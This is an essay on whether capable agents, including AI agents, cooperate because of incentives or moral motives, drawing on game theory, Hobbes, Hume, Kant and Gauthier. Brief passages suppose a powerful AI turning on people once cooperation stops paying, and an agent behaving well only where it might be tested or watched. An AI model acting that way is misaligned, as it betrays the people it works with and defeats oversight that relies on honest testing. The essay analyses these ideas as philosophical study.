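# Why capable agents might cooperate: structure or moral motivation

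## The question and the terms it needs

Two broad explanations of why agents with different goals often cooperate are that cooperating benefits them in their situation, and that they care about one another or about doing right. For example, suppose Ruth sells flour and Hal sells salt in the same market, and both give full weight. Ruth does it because customers who caught her cheating would go elsewhere and warn their neighbours. She would give short weight if it paid better over the year. Hal does it because he thinks cheating is wrong, and he would think so even if the customer were a foreigner passing through. A buyer could deal with both of them for years without noticing a difference.

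Philosophers have argued since Hobbes about whether self-interest gives people enough reason to keep their agreements, and game theorists took up a version of the question in the 1950s. Researchers studying AI agents have recently returned to it. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish other-regarding preferences from instrumental reasons to cooperate, and argue that many mechanisms can produce much the same behaviour. If an AI agent gives up its own chance of finishing a task so that other agents can finish theirs, we cannot tell from the act alone whether it values their success for its own sake or expects their success to serve some goal of its own.

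### Pressure, motive and convergence

An agent *cooperates* when it acts for a joint gain although a selfish alternative would benefit it more in that single encounter. It *defects* when it takes the selfish alternative. *Structural pressure* means the features of a situation that make cooperation serve an agent's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, whatever those goals are. Ruth is under strong structural pressure because her customers come back, talk to each other, and in some cases own scales they can use to check what she sells them. *Moral motivation* means being moved by other people's interests, or by a moral norm, for their own sake, as Hal is. Most people presumably have some of both, and the definitions allow an agent to have two sufficient reasons for the same act.

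Agents may also cooperate because they share goals, which is neither structural pressure nor moral motivation. Perrault and Wilder describe agents whose goals happen to align and who help each other only when they expect the help to advance those goals. For example, two members of a chess club who detest each other may still coach each other before a match because both want the club to win the league. Their help depends on what they happen to want rather than on structural pressure, and neither needs to care about the other.

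*Structural convergence* is the claim that capable agents with different goals come to cooperate because their situation makes cooperation advantageous. *Moral convergence* is the claim that capable agents come to hold similar moral values and are motivated by them. Either could be true without the other. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a more demanding version of the moral claim. It requires convergence to be widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people with power reach the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Moral convergence as defined above does not require accuracy, so agents could converge on mistaken values. Forethought also considers a route that combines trade and compromise with partial convergence, in which only some people converge or people care only in part. That route draws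 on both the structural and moral claims.

A *capable agent* is one that is good at predicting, planning and reaching its goals, whatever they are. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The definition leaves out moral insight because including it would make moral convergence half true by stipulation. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for any pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he is intelligent in Bostrom's sense because he can still plan flawlessly around his odd preference.

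Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose. He discusses staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Structural convergence amounts to the claim that cooperation should be added to this list, at least in the situations capable agents are likely to face.

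### A single exchange

Suppose Ruth and another trader exactly like her exchange sealed sacks once. Each can fill the sack properly or pad it with sand. They will never meet again, and nobody else will hear how the trade went. The numbers below are the traders' payoffs, with the first trader's listed first.

| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader defects |
|---|---|---|
| First trader cooperates | 3 and 3 (total 6) | 0 and 5 (total 5) |
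| First trader defects | 5 and 0 (total 5) | 1 and 1 (total 2) |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-party game in which each party does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the other trader sends a full sack, Ruth gets 3 by sending a full one and 5 by cheating. If the other trader cheats, she gets 0 by being honest and 1 by cheating. Defection is better for her in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperation. The other trader reasons the same way, and they end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone.

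According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to confess against the other. Ordinary trade can have the same structure. In one of the entry's examples, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, although both would gain from a swap.

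The argument for defecting requires only that each trader know her own payoffs. She does not have to predict what the other will do or assume the other is rational. Greater intelligence does not change the conclusion, since a more capable agent can make the same two comparisons at least as well. For the exchange to succeed, either the situation or what the traders care about has to change.

The first change is to what the traders care about. If two traders in the same exchange each weigh the other's payoff equally with their own, each ranks the outcomes by their totals, which are 6 if both are honest, 5 if one cheats, and 2 if both do. Honesty now yields 6 rather than 5 against an honest partner, and 5 rather than 2 against a cheat. Cooperation therefore dominates, and these two traders no longer face a dilemma, though the sacks and their contents are the same as before.

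A weaker concern for the other party is not always enough to make mutual cooperation stable. Suppose each trader values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better only if *w* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better if *w* is above 1/4. A trader who cares half as much about her partner as about herself would therefore cheat an honest partner but send a full sack to one who cheats.

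These sums also depend on the assumption that a unit of payoff is worth the same whoever gets it. The argument for defecting does not need this assumption, because the selfish trader only compares her own payoffs with each other.

Hal may not add up the payoffs at all. He thinks cheating is wrong, which is different from wanting the largest total, and the two motives can lead to different choices. If the payoff for cheating an honest partner rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a cheat and his victim now get 7 in total, while two honest traders get 6. An agent who maximises the total would cheat an honest partner in that game, and Hal would not. Some definitions of the dilemma exclude such cases by requiring that mutual cooperation give each party at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. With the usual payoffs of 5 and 0, that average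 is 2.5, so the standard game qualifies. Concern for others' interests and loyalty to a norm are both moral motivations, and in the standard game both lead an agent to cooperate, which is one reason people seldom separate them.

The payoffs don't have to be selfish either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a group whose members rationally pursue any goals may have less success than if they had not. Suppose that one trader gives every penny she earns to a hospital and the other gives every penny to a lifeboat station. If each cares only about her own cause, the payoff table is unchanged, and both causes get less money than if the traders had cooperated. "Selfish" in the definition of cooperation therefore has to cover whatever best serves the agent's own goals, however generous those goals are. The dilemma disappears if the agents give weight to each other's goals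 or follow a norm about how to treat each other.

### Four questions in one

Arguments about why agents cooperate often conflate several questions that can have different answers. Game theory deals most fully with whether cooperation arises at all. The best-known way to encourage it is repeated interaction, because each agent then has future business to lose.

Whether agents cooperate is a separate question from whom they cooperate with. Traders who never cheat one another may still fix prices against their customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, which covers theories that ground morality or government in mutual agreement, describes a far worse case. It summarises Charles Mills's argument that white people had a real, often unspoken contract among themselves to enforce white supremacy. If Mills is right, the parties to that contract cooperated with one another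 for centuries.

An agent's reason for cooperating can also affect whether it keeps cooperating when circumstances change. Perrault and Wilder give the example of an AI agent that cooperates with a copy of itself, either out of concern for its group or because copies usually share its goals. These motives may produce the same behavior until the interests of the agent and its copy diverge. An agent that was relying on shared goals should then stop cooperating, while one concerned for its group should continue even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own.

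The last question is whether the cooperation counts as moral, and philosophers disagree about whether that depends on the motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Southwood objects that self-interested morality gives a wrongdoer no reason for guilt. If Ruth cheated and lost her customers, she could be angry with herself for being foolish, but she would have no reason to feel guilty. Anita Superson describes an opposing view, held by what she calls the motive skeptic, that it is enough to act morally, even without a moral reason. On this view, it is enough that Ruth gives her customers full sacks of flour, even if she does so only to keep their business.

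Similar conduct is also poor evidence of similar values. Forethought points out that people who think a good life consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of satisfied preferences both want better health care because health is useful on both views, even if neither group values it in itself. Forethought expects this sort of agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue their ideals more exactly, because a life optimised for pleasure and one optimised for satisfied preferences would look less and less alike. People also conform because unusual moral views bring disapproval and make it harder to trade with others. Disagreement is likewise poor evidence of different values. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may share all their basic values and differ only about what legalisation would lead to.

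### Three positions

Some hold that structure is enough, and that cooperation does not depend on moral motives, though such motives may exist. On this view, a world of Ruths would work well enough, provided that customers return and word gets around. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two reasons why anyone would accept morality: other people can harm us, and we all stand to gain from working with them. Neither reason depends on caring about anybody. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) makes a similar claim about repeated games, writing that the prospect of future dealings provides a basis for cooperation "even among egoists". Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, extends the idea to agents with different values who compete for power. Each may expect to do better from a compromise than from a fight in which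 the winner takes all.

Bostrom challenges the structural position by imagining a very powerful agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. The agent may cooperate with people for as long as that helps the calculation, but it would turn on them as soon as it expected destroying them to yield more decimals. A defender of structure can reply that people should keep the situation from changing in that way, for instance by preserving a balance of power. The case for structure then depends on how likely they are to succeed.

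Others think that cooperation requires moral motivation. Jean Hampton argued that agents who valued dealing with others only for what they got out of it would be unlikely to keep their agreements, because the reasoning that made them defect before an agreement would still apply afterwards. They would already need some natural inclination towards morality. The strong form of this position is that purely self-interested agents could not sustain cooperation at all, which is hard to believe of Ruth and her regular customers. The weak form is that they could sustain it only where someone is watching and able to respond, and that wider or more durable cooperation requires people like Hal. The weak form is compatible with nearly everything Axelrod claims.

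The remaining position is that structure works by producing moral motives. Bostrom distrusts instrumental cooperation, but he describes one way this could happen. An agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to do its part. It could solve this problem by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify that it had. That would be a *commitment*, an arrangement or disposition that makes an agent's future conduct credible to others. The agent would have adopted the goal for selfish reasons, but from then on it would keep its promises for their own sake. David Gauthier proposed something similar for people. He argued that they do best by becoming disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition.

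It can also happen without anyone planning it. Forethought cites the Mormon Church. Its president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, while the US government was pressing the church to end the practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. Ruth, after thirty years of giving full weight, may find that she would be ashamed to cheat even a stranger. People who hold this position can disagree about whether such a motive would outlast the pressure that formed it.

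The answer matters most to an *excluded party*, someone who is affected by an agent's conduct but can neither benefit nor harm the agent, so structural pressure alone gives the agent no reason to treat them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives severely disabled people, the global poor and animals as examples of those whom an agreement for mutual advantage risks leaving out. Their protection would have to come from somebody's moral motivation or from a third party strong enough to insist on it.

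## What would tell the two accounts apart

When cooperation pays, both accounts predict that agents will cooperate, so observing cooperation can't show which account is right. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the example of a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child buys as cheaply as anyone else. Kant says this honest service is not enough to make us believe that the merchant acts from duty, because in a busy market his own advantage requires the same prices.

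Kant considers whether the merchant acts from duty, from a direct liking for his customers, or for his own advantage. He finds the case easy because nobody would assume that a merchant sets fair prices out of love for his customers, and he concludes that the merchant acted only for advantage. But Kant can be sure of that only because he invented the merchant. A real customer would know the prices and the state of trade, and both would be the same if the merchant were Hal. The philosopher David Velleman retells the example with two shopkeepers much like Ruth and Hal, except that the dutiful one would prefer to shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden.

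The two motives can be told apart when a person stands to gain from dishonesty. In another of Kant's examples, someone in a tight spot considers making a promise he does not intend to keep. Prudence may advise against it, since losing people's trust could harm him more than the trouble he is in. But Kant points out that abandoning prudence can sometimes be very advantageous. In that case, someone honest only out of prudence would have a reason to lie, unlike someone honest from duty.

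### The ring of Gyges

Plato had already proposed a test of this kind in *The Republic* (about 360 BC). Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of a shepherd named Gyges who finds a ring that can make him invisible, then uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man and an unjust man who each had such a ring would both steal and kill as they pleased, arguing that people act justly only when they can't safely do otherwise.

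Glaucon made up the result as well as the experiment, so the story is not evidence for the structural account. Plato even has him tell Socrates that he doesn't believe the argument and wants to hear someone refute it. The design is still useful because it tests whether the same agent behaves differently once the penalty is gone. But the ring also gives its owner the power to rob or kill anyone he likes, and that power might have corrupted a just man who went wrong.

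Glaucon also describes a harsher test. A man who seems just receives honours and gifts, so we can't know whether he is just for their sake. Glaucon therefore gives the just man a reputation for the worst injustice that lasts until he dies. The ring only makes wrongdoing safe, but under this test honesty earns the man nothing and he suffers as if he were a criminal. If he stays honest anyway, it is hard to see what selfish reason he could have.

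Kant uses the same method to separate two moral motives. He imagines a kind man whose grief has left him with no sympathy for others. If the man still helps people in distress, Kant says, he does it from duty. Kant holds that only acts done from duty have moral worth.

### Five conditions

Structural pressure depends on others being able to notice what an agent does, remember it and respond, so the two accounts should make different predictions when any of these abilities is missing. They also differ about what happens when cooperation hurts an outsider, and about whether good motives are enough without assurance that others will cooperate.

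| Condition | If cooperation depends on structure | If cooperation depends on moral motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody observes the conduct | Agents defect once they are confident that nobody will find out | Agents keep cooperating |
| No future dealings remain | Agents defect in the last exchange | Agents cooperate to the end |
| The partner is an excluded party | Agents take whatever they want from it | Agents hold back, if their concern or their norm covers that party |
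| The cooperation would harm a third party | Agents go ahead if the third party can't make them pay for it | Agents refuse, or give up some of the gain |
| The agents are moral but have no assurance about each other | Cooperation fails until something makes their conduct credible | Cooperation survives, if moral motivation is enough by itself |

Secrecy and the end of dealings are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. If Ruth secretly pads a regular customer's sack with sand, she still has future business with him. If she cheats everybody openly on the day she leaves town, she has no future business with them, but they may write to warn the next town. A good test removes both the risk of exposure and the prospect of future business, as the single exchange of sealed sacks between strangers does.

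Cooperating with an excluded party brings no joint gain, so we can look for restraint instead. Suppose Ruth's mill will foul a stream unless she pays to keep the water clean, and the people downstream are too poor to buy flour or to sue her. If she pays, and her customers neither know nor care, structural pressure does not explain her choice. If she fouls the stream, she may still have moral motives, since she may care about her customers and not think about anyone else.

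Harm to a third party is an unusual condition because moral motivation predicts less cooperation. When a rival miller proposes to fix the price of flour, a purely self-interested Ruth agrees if the buyers have nowhere else to go. Hal would probably refuse. The condition therefore helps identify agents who merely go along with whoever they are dealing with. Its weakness is that loyalty to one's partners is also a moral norm, and an agent who put that norm first would join the price-fixing for moral reasons.

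The lack of assurance instead tests whether moral motivation is sufficient. In the exchange of sealed sacks with the usual payoffs, suppose each trader would feel guilt that lowers her payoff by 3 units (an invented figure) if she cheated an honest partner, but no guilt if she cheated a dishonest one. Cheating an honest partner now gives her 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 she gets by being honest. Against a dishonest partner, cheating still gives her 1 and honesty 0. If she thinks her partner will be honest with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* from honesty and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from cheating, so she sends a full sack only if *p* is above 1/2.

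Two such traders who each put the chance at 40% will cheat each other, although both would rather have been honest together. To an observer they look exactly like two selfish traders. The observer could tell the difference by letting one of them see that the other has already sent a full sack. A selfish trader would still cheat, and a trader with this sort of guilt would not. The problem doesn't arise for traders who weigh each other's payoffs equally with their own.

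People with good motives can also fail to cooperate because they disagree about what is right. Kavka's (1995) *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* argues against James Madison's claim that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka's angels can disagree about how far moral principles reach and how to apply them to a particular case. He doesn't think voluntary arbitration would solve this, because an angel who ranked some other value above agreement might refuse to promise to accept the ruling, or might break the promise when that value was at stake. So when cooperation breaks down, we can't infer that the parties were selfish.

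### If structure produces the motives

If structure produces moral motives, what we should expect from an agent depends on its history. Suppose Ruth has given full weight for thirty years, and then her regular customers move away and the town stops inspecting scales. If she was honest only out of prudence, she should stop giving full weight as soon as she understands what has changed. If she is like Hal, she should continue. If thirty years of honest trading have given her a conscience, she should continue for some time, and the motive may then slowly weaken because nothing supports it any more.

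A slow decline could also come from selfish traders who take months to discover that nobody is checking. An experimenter could rule that out by announcing the end of inspections to all traders on the day it happens. Selfish traders should then change their behavior at once, and any remaining delay would need another explanation.

Honesty in the market could also decline without anyone becoming less honest. Ruth might keep her conscience until she retires, while her apprentices, who never had a regular customer to lose, fail to develop one. To see this, we would need records of each trader's conduct rather than an average for the whole market. If the motive never weakens, Ruth will behave just like Hal in every row of the table. We could then learn where her motive came from only by comparing people who had traded under different conditions.

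This view makes a less definite prediction about excluded parties, because a conscience that grew out of dealings with customers might or might not extend to the people downstream.

### How much one observation is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly an observation supports one account over the other. We multiply our initial odds on the two accounts by the ratio of the observation's probability under one to its probability under the other. As an example with invented numbers, suppose we want to know whether a particular trader is moved by morality or only by her own advantage, and we start with even odds.

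| Observation | Probability if self-interested | Probability if morally motivated | Odds on moral motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cooperates while observed | 0.95 | 0.95 | Stay at 1 to 1 |
| She cooperates unobserved in the last round | 0.1 | 0.7 | Rise to 7 to 1 |
| She defects unobserved in the last round | 0.9 | 0.3 | Fall to 1 to 3 |

Seeing her cooperate in public, even a thousand times, does not change the odds between the two accounts, because both make it equally likely. One act of unobserved cooperation in the last round raises the probability of moral motivation from 50% to 87.5%. A sceptic who began at 10% would move to about 44% and could reasonably remain unconvinced.

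Kant denied that experience could ever settle with complete certainty whether an action was done from duty alone. The example is consistent with his view, since no finite number of such observations raises the probability to 100%. But odds of 7 to 1 would be enough for most decisions about whom to trust.

The sevenfold shift depends on the 0.1 probability that a self-interested agent cooperates when it seems to have nothing to lose. Anything that gives such an agent another reason to cooperate raises that figure. At 0.5, the ratio drops from 7 to 1.4, and the observation raises a 50% prior to only about 58%.

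### What can confuse the result

A selfish agent might act honestly out of habit. Kant's prudent man wonders whether it would be safest to make a habit of never giving a false promise, since the consequences of a lie are so hard to foresee. A trader with that habit might fill a stranger's sack properly without asking whether honesty pays this time, and so pass the test even though her reasons were selfish. Habit should matter less when the stakes are high, the task is unfamiliar and she has time to think, so it is better to test her under those conditions.

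A chance to cheat in secret tells the two accounts apart only if the agent believes that nobody will find out, and few agents can check this as thoroughly as Gyges checked his ring of invisibility. Suppose cheating would gain Ruth 2 units and getting caught would lose her future business worth 100. Cheating is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of getting caught is below 2%. A self-interested agent with a lot to lose may therefore behave well in almost any situation that could be a trap, which is a serious problem for tests on language models. In *The Republic*, Glaucon's brother Adeimantus raises a similar worry with the objection that nobody can hide from the gods. A man who believed that could wear the ring and stay honest out of prudence.

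The economist Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows how much an agent's beliefs can matter. He uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski compares proposers who want only their own payoff with proposers who care equally about both, each under three beliefs about which offers the responder would accept. With $12 to divide, their best offers are as follows.

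| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| One half for an offer of nothing, rising to certainty at an even split | $3 | $6 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to certainty at an even split | $6 | $6 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to certainty only at the full $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. If we knew that a proposer held the belief in the top row, we could infer from a $6 offer that she was fair, but if she held the belief in the middle row, we couldn't tell from the offer whether she was fair or selfish. Manski proposes asking people how likely they think each outcome is and using their answers together with their choices. In a test of secret cheating, we would ask the trader how likely she thought it was that someone would find out.

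**Correlated decisions.** An agent that meets an exact copy of itself may expect the copy to make the same choice it does. It then compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and may cooperate in secret, in the last round, without caring about the copy. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but the test can mislead us if the agent follows it, even if it is unsound. Pairing the agent with a partner that makes decisions very differently avoids the problem.

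**Imitation of moral talk.** An agent can learn to speak as moral people do without having their motives. Adeimantus imagines a clever young man who has heard his elders praise justice mainly for the good name it brings, and who decides that he only needs to appear virtuous. A language model can pick up moral phrases without any such scheming, from the human writing it learned from. It may also act in line with those phrases in situations that people often write about, so unfamiliar situations are a better test of its motives.

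Selection biases the sample of agents we observe, because cheats who are caught tend to be removed. Glaucon says that a man who gets caught is a bungler, and that the perfectly unjust man has the best reputation for justice. Suppose a market has 60 honest traders and 40 cheats, and inspectors catch and expel 30 of the cheats. The 70 remaining traders include 10 cheats, probably those best at hiding it. A clean record is therefore good evidence that a clumsy agent is honest, but much weaker evidence that a capable one is.

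### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Asking agents why they cooperate may not tell the two accounts apart, because a reputation for conscience is good for business, so Ruth has every reason to give the same answer as Hal. If both would say "because cheating is wrong" with probability 0.95, the answer doesn't change the odds, just as observed cooperation doesn't. Glaucon expects people to lie about this. He says that if someone had the ring and never used it to do wrong, others would think him an idiot but praise him to one another's faces, for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

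An honest answer may also be mistaken. Kant thought that even the most careful self-examination could not rule out that self-love secretly motivated an apparent sacrifice, and that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have. If Ruth no longer knows whether she gives full weight from conscience or from caution, we can't learn her motive by asking her, even if she answers sincerely.

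Some statements are better evidence than others. If Ruth admitted that she would give short weight to a stranger who was leaving town, we should probably believe her, because saying so could drive customers away. The probabilities that Manski wants to collect are also easier to check than reasons, because an investigator can compare them with how often cheats get caught. But a trader who cheated because she felt safe might later claim that she had expected to be caught, and one who stayed honest out of fear might claim that she had felt safe.

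## Philosophers on whether self-interest is enough

Thomas Hobbes, David Hume, Immanuel Kant and David Gauthier each imagined people who cared only about their own advantage, and considered how far that would lead them to keep their agreements. Because philosophers can stipulate motives that experimenters would have to infer, these thought experiments can help us judge whether structural pressure would be enough to make agents with no moral motivation cooperate.

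### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Without a government to fear, people attack each other for gain, safety and reputation, and nobody can rely on keeping what they grow or build. Everyone therefore has a reason to seek peace and to give up some freedom if others will do the same. But promising to do so isn't enough, because whoever acts first has no assurance that the other party will follow. Hobbes's solution is a government that makes the punishment for breaking a covenant greater than the benefit of breaking it.

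He then answers an objector, "the Foole", who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and may call it unjust to break them, but he asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable when it serves his own good, especially if it would make him powerful enough to ignore everyone else. His example is winning a kingdom by violence.

Hobbes limits his reply to cases in which the other party has already performed or some power can force performance. Otherwise, he thinks, there is no valid covenant to break. Suppose Hal has delivered his salt and Ruth owes him flour. With the usual payoffs, she gets 3 if she delivers and 5 if she keeps both. Hobbes would tell her that she can't survive alone where everyone is at war, and that no group would knowingly admit someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat her helpers. She could get in only by their mistake,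 which she can't foresee or rely on for her safety, so cheating would be unwise even if she happened to survive. Hobbes says much the same about rebels who seize a throne. They can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if they did, others would learn to overthrow them in the same way.

This is a good argument against breaking an agreement openly when one's life depends on having allies, but it is weaker against secret cheating. Hobbes writes that someone who breaks a covenant thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable, but people learn nothing from a breach they never discover. Their mistakes are also sometimes predictable. A practised swindler may have a fair idea of how often people fall for his story, and the Foole could plan to cheat only when the odds were good.

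Hobbes accepts that some people are just by character, the kind who scorn to owe their comfort to fraud and don't choose each act for its apparent benefit. But he thinks such people are rare, and that fear is the passion to count on in most people. His case for government therefore depends partly on an estimate of how common moral motivation is, and arguments about what people have reason to do can't settle that.

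### Hume's sensible knave

Hume's "sensible knave" is harder to answer than Hobbes's Foole, who wanted a throne, because the knave wants much less. In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that most of the virtues serve the person who has them, but allows that justice may be an exception. The knave may agree that society needs rules about property and still think that a particular dishonest act would add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much harm. He "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

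Hobbes's reply doesn't apply to Hume's knave, who keeps his word whenever anyone could tell and so never declares that he is willing to break it. Hume admits that it would be difficult to convince anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. But he argues that honest people find treachery repugnant and value peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves. He adds that knaves who plan to cheat moderately and in secret tend to meet a temptation they can't resist and lose their reputations for good. Hume considers even those who are never caught to be dupes, because they have given up the enjoyment of their own character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

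Only the warning about temptation appeals to self-interest alone, and its force depends on how well the knave judges risk. In the earlier case, Ruth would gain 2 units by cheating and lose 100 if exposed. If she puts the chance of exposure at 1% each time and is right, she gains an average of 1 unit per fraud. If she believes this but the true chance is 3%, she loses an average of 1 unit per fraud, and after 50 frauds she has only about a 22% chance of still having her reputation. So the warning is serious for overconfident knaves, but a knave who estimated the risks accurately could ignore it.

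Hume's other considerations work only for people who already have a conscience. If cheating would make Hal miserable, honesty is in his interest, but only because he already cares about being honest. Hume would not see this as a defect. He thinks self-love depends on some prior desire, and that a generous man who spends his money on friends loses no more than a miser who saves it all his life.

Earlier in the same discussion, Hume imagines a man who can shape his own disposition and must decide which desires to build his happiness on. Hume expects him to choose benevolence and friendship, which are pleasant in themselves and win other people's goodwill, whereas success in greed or ambition makes others jealous. People who fall short would like to be generous, he adds, but don't feel that way. If he is right, a selfish person who could choose his own feelings would have a selfish reason to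 stop being entirely selfish.

### Kant's nation of devils

Kant's essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) relies on institutions, rather than persuasion, to stop people from making exceptions for themselves. Kant imagines a crowd of thinking beings who all want general laws for their own preservation, though each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. They need a constitution under which their private intentions check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions. Kant says that even a race of devils could solve this problem, provided they can think. He was answering people who said that only a nation of angels could sustain a republic.

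Kant's method is to set people's powers against each other. For example, a market might pay its inspector a bounty for every dishonest trader he convicts, and pay traders a larger bounty for proving that an inspector took a bribe or invented a charge. Even if everyone were thoroughly selfish, most traders would still sell full sacks. Kant concludes that a state organized this way can force a man to be a good citizen even if he is not a morally good person.

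Scholars disagree about what Kant's devils are like, and the answer affects how much he thought self-interest could achieve. Otfried Höffe takes them to be prudent beings who cooperate when they all gain and otherwise tend towards dishonesty. Bark (2025), in *Evil, yet righteous*, describes much worse creatures, each willing to enslave or kill the others for its own satisfaction. Such devils would never leave the state of nature by choice. On this reading, Kant argues that coercive laws could make devils behave decently once they lived in a state, and leaves aside whether they would found one. William Clohesy also holds that the problem has a solution *for* devils rather than *by* them, and imagines a wise and very patient lawgiver who supplies their constitution from outside.

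If Höffe is right, self-interest could both build the institutions and keep them running, but Bark and Clohesy have it only keeping them running after someone else had built them. Kant suggests one way to get a state without a benevolent founder. He argues that even people with no internal quarrels would have to form a state to defend themselves against the neighbours pressing on them, so devils with hostile neighbours might do the same. He admits that these mechanisms are not reliable enough for us to predict peace, but he thinks they make it a reasonable goal to work towards.

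In another paper from the same year, Bark objects that Clohesy's devils would break the law if they had the slightest chance of getting away with it, so their legislator would need to be nearly as all-knowing as God. This seems too strong for devils who can weigh probabilities. If a crime gains a devil 5 units and the police catch one offender in five, a fine of more than 25 units makes the crime a bad bet. Crimes that would put the criminal in charge of the courts are harder to deter, because no fine will deter a devil who expects to control the courts that impose it. This is the Foole's case again.

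None of these commentators thinks that Kant based justice itself on self-interest. Bark explains that Kant counts an action as right if it is compatible with everyone's freedom under a universal law, whatever the agent's motive. A devil who leaves his neighbour's flour alone for fear of prison acts rightly, although he has no virtue. Kant's devils therefore illustrate purely structural convergence, produced mainly by coercion.

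### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people could keep agreements without anyone enforcing them. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) argues that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists usually define rationality as maximising one's own utility, a measure of how well an outcome satisfies one's preferences, so it is hard to see how a constraint on maximising could be rational. Gauthier's starting point is that people who maximise directly do badly in situations like the prisoner's dilemma.

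He compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what serves her best at the time. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in a fair joint arrangement if she expects her partners to do theirs and expects to do better than if everyone went their own way. Otherwise she acts like a straightforward maximiser. She will cooperate with a partner like herself even in the last round, when she has no future business to protect. An experimenter who saw this could easily mistake her for Hal, although she may not care about her partner. She and Hal would differ in how they treated excluded parties.

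Jordan Howard Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes how Gauthier compares two arguments about transparent traders, who can see each other's dispositions. One favours straightforward maximisation because a straightforward maximiser can take 5 from a cooperative partner, where a constrained maximiser would settle for 3. Gauthier rejects this argument because cooperative partners would recognise a straightforward maximiser and refuse to cooperate. The straightforward maximiser would then get 1 each time, while constrained maximisers who met each other would get 3.

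Gauthier thinks people are *translucent* rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Whether constraint is in a person's interest then depends on how often people judge correctly. Gauthier sets the payoff for exploiting a partner at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. The payoff for mutual cooperation is *u″*, and the payoff for mutual non-cooperation is *u′*, which is lower. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited. Ruth's expected payoffs are as follows.

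| Ruth's partner | Ruth is constrained | Ruth is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained (chance *r*) | *pu″* + (1 − *p*)*u′* | *q* + (1 − *q*)*u′* |
| Straightforward (chance 1 − *r*) | (1 − *q*)*u′* | *u′* |

If we weight each row by its chance, a constrained Ruth expects *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*. A straightforward Ruth expects *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*). Both start from *u′*, which is what Ruth would get if nobody ever cooperated. Constraint adds her gains from cooperating and subtracts her losses to cheats, while straightforward maximising adds her gains from cheating others. Constraint is the better disposition if

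*rp*(*u″* − *u′*) > *rq*(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

Suppose *u″* is 2/3, *u′* is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first term on the right is then 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time and straightforward maximisers fool them 20% of the time, both dispositions yield 0.4 on average. If recognition improves to 80%, constraint yields about 0.43, while straightforward maximising still yields 0.4. The required ratio depends heavily on the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.

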